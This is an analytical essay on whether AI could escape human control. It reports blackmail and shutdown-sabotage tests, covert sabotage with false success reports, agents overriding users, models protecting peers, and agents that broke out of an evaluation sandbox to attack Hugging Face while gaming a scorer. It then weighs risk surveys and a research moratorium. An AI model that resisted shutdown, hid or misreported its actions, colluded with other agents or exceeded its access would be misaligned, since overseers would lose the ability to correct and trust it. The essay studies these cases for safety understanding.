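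This survival drive would differ from the coffee robot's. A robot that valued survival only as a means of fetching coffee would have no reason to resist being switched off once the coffee had arrived, but one that had learned to value survival for its own sake would still have a reason. Experimenters can therefore try to tell the two apart by asking a system to shut down after it has finished its work.

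The people who wrote the training data also retire from jobs, obey courts and give their lives for their children, so imitation could teach a model to accept authority as well as to resist it. They also disagree with one another, so it isn't clear whose aims a model would adopt. Developers then train the model further, which may strengthen some of these habits and weaken others. Russell's argument makes a survival drive plausible, but researchers have to test models to find out how strong any such drive is.

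### Blackmail

The best-known test comes from the system card for Claude 4, the safety report Anthropic published with those models in 2025. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the set-up, in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced by a new system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

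Anthropic then tested 16 models, including some from its competitors. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a deliberately extreme variant, the models could kill a company executive by cancelling a life-saving emergency alert.

Critics call these scenes contrived. The researchers put a threat and a guilty secret in the same inbox, and in fiction a secret that appears at such a moment is there for somebody to use. A model trained on a lot of fiction may simply have continued the story. If so, the 96 percent is a poor guide to how often models would blackmail people in ordinary offices, where such convenient secrets are rare. That explanation would do little to reassure an engineer whose model had access to his real email, because blackmail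 would harm him just as much whatever had caused it.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, considers two explanations for the behaviour. Later stages of training might have rewarded it by accident, or the model might have learned it in the first stage, when it was trained to predict text, and later training might have failed to remove it. Anthropic now thinks the second explanation is largely right. When the model was trained, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with.

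This gives Russell's imitation argument some support, since models learn to imitate people in the first stage. But the behaviour was fairly easy to change, and imitation can also make a model behave better. Anthropic first trained a model on examples in which it declined to misbehave in scenarios much like the test, which cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3 percent. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

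Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. A perfect score can be misleading if the training resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on artificial scenarios similar to the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from those scenarios.

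### Shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let someone turn them off. It gave them a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown program so that it could finish, and sometimes did so even when Palisade had told it in advance to allow the shutdown.

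Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test of the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem, as instructed, which triggered the shutdown.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice arrives without warning | 7% |
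| Instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions add that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown notice arrives only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 percent overstates how often models interfered with shutdown, because the strict measure also counted a model as failing to comply if it tried to save its work or hand in its answers early. But in some runs a model did interfere, for example by trying to disable the shutdown program. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 percent of those cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

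The last two rows of the table are evidence against a strong desire to survive. Gemini did not resist permanent replacement when it was clear which instruction took priority, and it did not resist shutting down once its work was done. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved the same way in 500 runs of each version. The coffee robot's motive fits these results better than an inherited fear of death.

These results don't show that clearer instructions always work. If a model complies in all 1,000 runs, its true rate of refusal could still be about 0.3 percent, or about 3,000 refusals in a million shutdowns. Palisade also clarified its instructions, and some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's own. The DeepMind researchers don't claim that their wording would work in other settings, and they accept that the results are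 compatible with a mild preference for survival.

A commenter on the post objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. He thought the model avoided shutdown because staying on would help it finish its task, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and that clear instructions only outweighed this reasoning. Developers can write an instruction against each bad behaviour they think of, but they won't think of them all. One of the researchers replied that the test results could be explained by a narrow form of convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because of its current task, without assuming a general habit of self-preservation acquired in training.

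Both explanations can be right. Russell's question applies whether a machine disables its off switch to preserve itself or to finish its maths, since people lose control either way. The reason for the resistance matters a great deal for the remedy, because a clear order will stop a machine that resists only when its priorities are unclear, but not one that carries on after recognising that it has gone beyond its orders.

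### Where Russell overstates the tests

Russell told the Hindustan Times summit that "we know for a fact" that AI systems have a very strong self-preservation instinct, citing how they act when they believe someone might turn them off. The tests don't establish this. Some models resisted replacement or shutdown in scenarios that researchers designed to provoke them, but Gemini stopped resisting when its instructions were clear. It is also uncertain whether the models believed the threat, since Gemini often suspected the scenario was a puzzle.

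Russell also told Sinha that a system had chosen to kill a human being rather than switch itself off, and that models seem to consider themselves more valuable than any individual human. He may have had Anthropic's emergency-alert scenario in mind. That scenario involved a fictional executive, and the researchers wrote it as an extreme case. A model's choice in such a scenario can't support a general claim about how models rank their own lives against people's. Russell could accurately say that several leading models of 2025 were willing to harm fictional people to avoid being replaced, which is alarming enough.

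### Newer models

By 2026 researchers were studying other kinds of disobedience. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory whose team planned to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. In the story, the model under test had already objected that the altered model would be unable to withdraw its consent, and the project leader had overruled it.

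Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it made the procedure do nothing, reported that the run had succeeded, and disclosed the change only when the project leader asked specific questions. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, concealed an unauthorised change once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. But many of those ten openly overrode the team, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

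Each model had only 20 runs, so Gemini's true rate of covert sabotage could be anywhere from about 34 to 74 percent, and a model that never did this in its 20 runs could still do it up to about 16 percent of the time. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would bring out bad behaviour and adjusted them to particular models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Gemini said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

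These models acted on an ethical objection, which some readers may share, and not to protect their own survival. GPT-5.5 did the same in a run where it worked for a fictional businessman who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. The model helped him at first, then found stronger evidence and told a lawyer. He ordered it to stop acting, but it warned the investors while he was away. Many people would admire an employee who did that, but the model still acted after its user had told it to stop. A machine that disobeys for good reasons will also disobey when it wrongly believes its reasons are good.

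Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, describes findings that some models also protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive, by inflating those models' scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism. This is a problem for plans that rely on machines to check each other, because a checker that protects its peers is colluding with them even without an agreement.

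Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory, in a situation no researcher had designed. A volunteer who maintains widely used software rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind. The attack did little harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and use weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate, isolated environments, without some of the safeguards used in its public products. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for each other, reached the internet, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

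Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

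The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. They had quickly found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check their methods. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 sought information about the scorer, and 66 showed a broader interest in gaining access or equipment that the group could share. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that worries about the scorer drove much of the behaviour. OpenAI's actual scorer didn't check the agents' methods, so the attack didn't improve their results.

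Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and had quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' doubts rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task's intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access because it considered this manipulative. Only a handful considered telling a human, and none did.

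Unclear instructions explained Gemini's behaviour, but they can't explain this, because the agents were told which method they had to use and that any other would fail. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded complicated forms of cheating, and that forbidden communication between agents had become more common as the training went on. It also found that agents took on each other's goals too readily. One agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code, then ran it when another agent told it to. These aims came at least partly from training by reward, so Russell's account of machines copying people can't be the whole explanation.

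The incident is probably the clearest example so far of instrumental convergence outside a planned experiment. Nobody asked the agents to acquire passwords, computers or allies, but agents with very different tasks all went after them because they might prove useful. The agents do not seem to have had a strong instinct for self-preservation, however. Several volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One had a very large budget left but judged its chance of passing to be close to zero, and agreed to stop early. Another promised to help, tried to put it off for two hours, and gave in when a fellow agent pressed it.

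### How people regained control

Luck seems to have helped end the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs. OpenAI didn't detect the intrusion until a week later, so the shutdown was probably not a response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed they had lost access, and one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

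Other agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a cluster of research computers. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. On 20 July it linked the attack to its agents. It then locked away the research model and delayed some of its training.

People could have acted much sooner. An OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who dealt with a security problem on 5 July didn't understand what the messages meant. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody had turned it on for these tests. That is encouraging evidence for monitoring, though the estimate is OpenAI's own and was made in hindsight.

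OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to break into its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. But a low rate per agent may not be enough when agents recruit each other. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, there would be about an 86 percent chance that at least one would start one. In July a single agent started the main board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

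Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their evidence that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is therefore weaker than their evidence of what the agents did. They also didn't study whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and they didn't check OpenAI's account of its own response.

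### What the developers conclude

Two months before the incident, Anthropic judged that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. It added that its checks were "not yet sufficient to rule out" Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. Afterward, OpenAI wrote that models were reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control" and called the incident a warning shot. Cotra, giving her personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

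These judgments can be reconciled, because a model can misbehave often and still be unable to do anything people couldn't undo. The agents in July did serious damage to two companies' security, but OpenAI says they didn't touch its customers' data or interrupt its products, and nobody has suggested that they came close to a catastrophe.

However, a low rating may depend on safeguards that fail. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents before July, but the agents got through them by combining weaknesses that nobody knew about. A low rating based on those barriers would have been wrong. The companies are also judging their own products, and outside investigators have so far seen what the companies agreed to show them.

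### Machines that outmatch their overseers

No experiment has tested a machine more capable than the people in charge of it, and some of today's reassuring results may not last. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed a clear order to shut down in every run, but disobeying would have gained it very little at the time. As in the coffee robot calculation, a machine with the same aims could behave differently once it was good enough at avoiding detection. Tests will also become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising them, because a machine that knows it is being tested can behave well just for the test.

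Training could improve faster than the incentives to misbehave grow. Within about a year, Anthropic trained its models to stop resorting to blackmail in its own test, and OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible. But both companies found out what to correct by watching a model misbehave. People might get only one chance to watch a superintelligence misbehave, and they would have to recognise the misbehaviour.

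Mint reports a scenario from Russell in which AI systems cause serious harm, such as shutting down American air traffic control for several weeks, and the government tries to take them offline. The systems respond by taking over the internet, and people can remove them only by shutting it down, which would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people. The July agents were far from this. They made little effort to hide from people, and ending their runs stopped them. Cutting off their access worked less well. In early July OpenAI revoked agents' credentials and rebuilt the service they had been misusing, but agents soon found new ways to reach the internet. They then spread through another company's servers and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own computers, all to try to pass a test. Agents trying to prevent a shutdown could have used the same access.

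## How likely experts think a loss of control is

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took nothing that people couldn't take back, so calling a permanent loss of control plausible is a forecast. Such a loss is plausible only if a coherent series of steps could lead from today's world to one in which people can't regain control, no known barrier blocks any of the steps, and the probability is too large to ignore. Even a probability well below one half can be too large to ignore, which is why people insure their houses against fire although most houses never burn down.

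Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. Thirty percent thought a major risk to humanity from self-improving AI within five years was very plausible, 33 percent thought it somewhat plausible and 8 percent not at all plausible. These answers are hard to interpret without a definition of "plausible", because one researcher might call a 1 percent chance somewhat plausible, while another might mean 40 percent.

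People could lose control by handing over decisions one at a time, as the coffee firms did, or by building a machine that resists correction. No known law rules out either, but some critics doubt the more dramatic forecasts. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a virus that could wipe out humanity to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. His comparison is a reason to doubt extinction more than loss of control, because machines that ran companies and armies could keep power without killing anyone.

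Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Nobody could confirm a permanent loss of control until it was too late. But researchers can test individual steps toward it, such as whether models resist shutdown, and the results should raise or lower the forecast.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, in a report later published as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered AI systems that can plan, understand their situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. He estimated how likely each of six premises was to come true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones did.

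| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
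| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last premise is a judgment about how bad the outcome would be, so the relevant figure for Russell's question is 5.4 percent. Spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070, that is a risk of about 0.1 percent a year.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points would make the final figure 12 percent, and lowering each by 10 points would make it just under 2 percent. Probably no one can know these probabilities to within 10 points. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

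Critics object that multiplying many premises tends to give too low a result. Six premises that are each 80 percent likely have only a 26 percent chance of all being true. People also find it hard to assume the earlier premises when they judge a later one. By the fifth step in Carlsmith's list, machines have already done over a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. Someone who still pictures today's machines may underestimate the chance of the next step, although damage on that scale might also alarm people into acting.

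The number of premises is partly the writer's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's argument, adds a claim that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. If Carlsmith had added this as a seventh premise with a probability of 80 percent and left the others unchanged, his estimate would have fallen from 5 percent to 4 percent.

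Carlsmith also restated his argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this did little to guard against bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. His estimate leaves out routes that don't depend on machines seeking power, including most of what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. That omission is a better reason than the fact that he multiplied probabilities to think 5 percent is too low for the chance of people losing control in any way.

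### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. (Half of the answers are at or below the median.)

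In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of them how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

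Grace and colleagues asked the question in three versions, and the wording affected the answers. The median was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the third, which asked about people's inability to control AI causing the same outcome. These medians are inconsistent, because an outcome caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered each version, so none of them had to give inconsistent answers. Mentioning control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

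The latest survey included a similar question and had a higher median. AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the tests and incidents of the next two years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the general question. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave one of at least 25 percent.

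The spread of estimates may matter more than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less and a quarter at 25 percent or more. His conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is a bit strong, since even an estimate of 1 percent is far from a dismissal, but the researchers disagree too much for any figure to be called a consensus.

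Only about 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part. Depending on how the rest would have answered, the share of all invited researchers who would give a chance of at least 10 percent could in principle be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent. The real error is probably much smaller, but its direction is unclear. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might have been biased towards alarm. But people who choose a career in AI may be unusually hopeful about it. AI Impacts also thinks its latest survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it recruits from.

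The answers depend heavily on who gives them. In an extreme example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on the subject almost the same question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

Researchers who consider the risk serious may still worry more about other risks from AI. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 percent said the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern.

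The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes wide disagreement among experts about the possibility of losing control. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause such a loss but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The attack on Hugging Face five months later is more evidence of improvement in those areas, but it doesn't settle how likely a permanent loss of control is.

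### Experts and superforecasters

Knowing how AI works doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI experts with superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting other events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions an earlier tournament in which the institute found that the experts' median probability of extinction from AI this century was about 3 percent, while the superforecasters' was about 0.4 percent.

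The two groups are much closer on smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the public 35 percent. But such an event could happen without a loss of control. The forecasters most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

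The institute also asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
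| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures don't measure loss of control either, because a terrorist could cause mass deaths with an obedient machine, and people could lose control permanently without anyone dying. The comparison between the scenarios is still useful, because experts may have better grounds for thinking that rapid progress increases the risk than for estimating its size. They argued that faster progress leaves governments less time to adapt.

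Headlines often use "catastrophe" for very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results within five years. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to about $100 billion even if no machine escaped human control.

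### What company heads and their researchers say

In November 2026 Russell told NDTV that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent if they succeed. Their public statements support only part of this. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement gave no probability.

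Two of the five company heads have given figures in Russell's range. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Elon Musk of xAI has put the chance of annihilation at about 20 percent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said only that the risk isn't zero. Russell is right that some company heads consider the danger serious, but he goes too far when he attributes numerical estimates of extinction to all five.

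The top of his range matches the estimate of Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at at least 10 percent, a figure he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts it at more than 10 percent within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

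These numbers aren't directly comparable. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, objects that insiders' estimates cover different periods and rest on different conditions. Extinction is also a narrower outcome than loss of control. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, another prominent AI safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but gives no number.

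The most vocal insiders also don't speak for everyone in their companies. Irving and Nanda appear in interviews that Palisade Research published in 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

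### Russell's estimates of when AGI will arrive

Russell's predictions about AGI have varied more than his argument. In February 2026 he told Amitabh Sinha, in *75 per cent chance that current AI development pathways would not lead*, that the current push for AGI had about a 75 percent chance of failing. In November, Mint reported him as saying that AGI was one to four years away, though Hindustan Times attributed similar dates to the heads of AI companies.

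If Mint is right, Russell changed his mind a great deal in nine months, most likely because of the progress in mathematics that he described in the same conversation. He may not have changed his mind at all if Hindustan Times is right.

The 10 to 50 percent chance of extinction that he attributes to company heads applies only "if they succeed". His February estimate gives them a 25 percent chance of success, which would make the overall risk from the present push 2.5 to 12.5 percent. Anyone who quotes the higher figures as the chance that AI will kill everyone leaves out the chance that the companies fail.

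AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on the question they are asked. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date 56 years later, 2098, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes evidence, from a limited set of predictions, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The estimate of 2042 fits that pattern, since it was made 18 years before that date. But in 2016 researchers gave a date 45 years away, so the wait implied by the AI Impacts dates has shortened.

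### Why the numbers are weak evidence, and how to use them

People trust weather forecasters' probabilities because it rains on about 30 percent of the days when good forecasters give a 30 percent chance of rain. No AI researcher has a comparable record of forecasting AGI, let alone a permanent loss of control. Experts also read the same arguments, so 1,000 similar answers aren't 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.

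A forecast may also depend on how the forecaster expects people to respond to the danger. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates would be a poor reason not to impose such rules, because the forecasters assumed that governments would impose them.

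The surveys still show that many researchers, not only a few eccentrics, take the risk seriously. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 26 percent of the researchers put the risk at 25 percent or more, and another 25 percent put it at 10 percent or more. Even if everyone else had said zero, the average would have been at least about 9 percent.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the researchers' average of 18 percent is about right, and that otherwise the risk is zero. He should still put the overall risk at nearly 2 percent. He could reasonably trust the researchers less than that, but to ignore the risk he would need a good reason to think that people will stay in control. The researchers' lack of a track record is not such a reason.

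## Stopping research until the question is answered

In 2023 an interviewer for the World Economic Forum's podcast asked Russell whether companies should be trying to build AGI. He said they should not "unless they already have a solution" for keeping control of such systems and making sure that society benefits, and that going ahead without one would be "completely irresponsible". His answer clearly states the stopping rule, under which nobody should pursue systems more powerful than people until someone can show how people would keep power over them.

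### What the rule would stop

A government could apply the rule by banning the research, by allowing research but banning anyone from building AGI, or by letting companies build AGI but not release it. Russell's words in 2023 were about building AGI. At other times he has backed both weaker and stronger measures.

In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He told the World Economic Forum that anyone who thought the letter would ban AI research had misunderstood it. The aim was to let regulation catch up. The pause could end before anyone had learned to control AGI, so it was a weaker demand than stopping research until the question is answered.

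That December, Russell told the Senate forum that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it. He admitted that "safe" was too vague a requirement. He wanted developers to prove that their systems would never cross certain "red lines", such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. He called such proofs necessary but not sufficient.

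According to *The Professor's Paradox* (2025), Russell was one of more than 1,000 people who signed an open letter in October 2025. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. This is very close to the stopping rule, except that the rule has no condition about public support.

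In February 2026 Russell told Sinha that a moratorium could be "very short", because anyone who developed safe AGI the next day would be free to use it. In June, according to Ainauten, he called for governments to license frontier systems before companies build and release them. He told NDTV in September that countries need guarantees that uncontrollable systems "cannot be built, let alone deployed".

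A company can lose control of a system it hasn't released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule about releases would not have covered them. But a ban on all research would stop the work on assistance games and safety proofs that might answer Russell's question. The policy that best fits his question is therefore a ban on building machines more powerful than humans, including training them and running them inside a company.

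### The case for the rule

Russell's main argument for stopping is that people couldn't undo the harm of losing control. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he compares life with more powerful machines to boarding an untested aeroplane that will never land and has to work perfectly forever. People can correct the mistake of waiting too long by building superintelligence later, but they can't correct the mistake of building it too soon. This favours waiting only if people use the time to learn something.

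He also puts the burden of proof on the builder. A company knows more about its system than anyone else and would keep most of the profit, while everyone would share the loss. If critics had to prove the danger first, companies could continue for as long as nobody understood their systems. In September 2023, Russell said red lines put "the existential risk on the company" (Fortune, 2023), because a company that crossed them could lose its business.

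Governments already treat nuclear power, aircraft and medicines this way, but they require approval at different stages. An aircraft maker builds and flies a prototype before getting a certificate, and a drug company tries a new medicine on volunteers before selling it. Regulators allow this because a failed test harms few people. Nuclear power is a better precedent for superintelligence, where a failed test might harm everyone, because a company usually needs a licence before it starts to build a reactor. Russell told the World Economic Forum that uncontrolled AGI would be like a nuclear industry that couldn't work out containment and so made its energy from open explosions.

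In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that some of those who warned about AI in 2023 and 2024 "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Russell could reply that this puts the burden of proof back on the critics. But Amodei has a point, because people need some evidence of danger before they ask for a proof of safety. Otherwise, makers of even ordinary products such as kettles would have to prove that their products couldn't cause a global catastrophe. Researchers' estimates of the risk from superintelligence and what AI agents did in July 2026 meet this low standard quite easily.

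### How small the risk would have to be

Russell told Sinha that safe had to mean "really, really safe", and asked whether people would tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, or one in a trillion. By September, according to InternetUA, he wanted the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems to be about 1 in 100 million a year, which is roughly how often an asteroid like the one that killed off the dinosaurs hits the Earth.

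The expected number of deaths is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For a disaster that killed all 8 billion people now alive, it would be:

| Probability of the disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10, once | 800 million |
| 1 in 100, once | 80 million |
| 1 in a million, once | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 million, every year | 800 a year |
| 1 in 100 million, every year | 80 a year |

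The limit may look too strict, since eighty expected deaths a year would be an excellent record for a major technology. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year. Someone who expects enormous benefits from superintelligence might also set the limit higher. Anyone who cares about people who might be born later has a reason to set it lower, because extinction would prevent their lives too. The arithmetic can't settle where the limit should be, but a 10 percent chance of extinction is far above any risk people accept elsewhere.

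Russell's figures comparing AI with nuclear power don't quite agree. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports him saying that European nuclear plants must keep their yearly risk of failure below 1 in 10 million, and that the AI industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". He mentioned engineers who put the risk of catastrophe at 60 or 70 percent, but that is only 6 or 7 million times the nuclear limit. His factor would fit a limit of 1 in 100 million and a risk of 10 to 50 percent.

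He also compares a one-off risk with a yearly one. A 10 percent risk spread over ten years is about 1 percent a year, which is still a million times the limit he gave in September. Companies couldn't close a gap that large by being somewhat more careful.

### What would count as an answer

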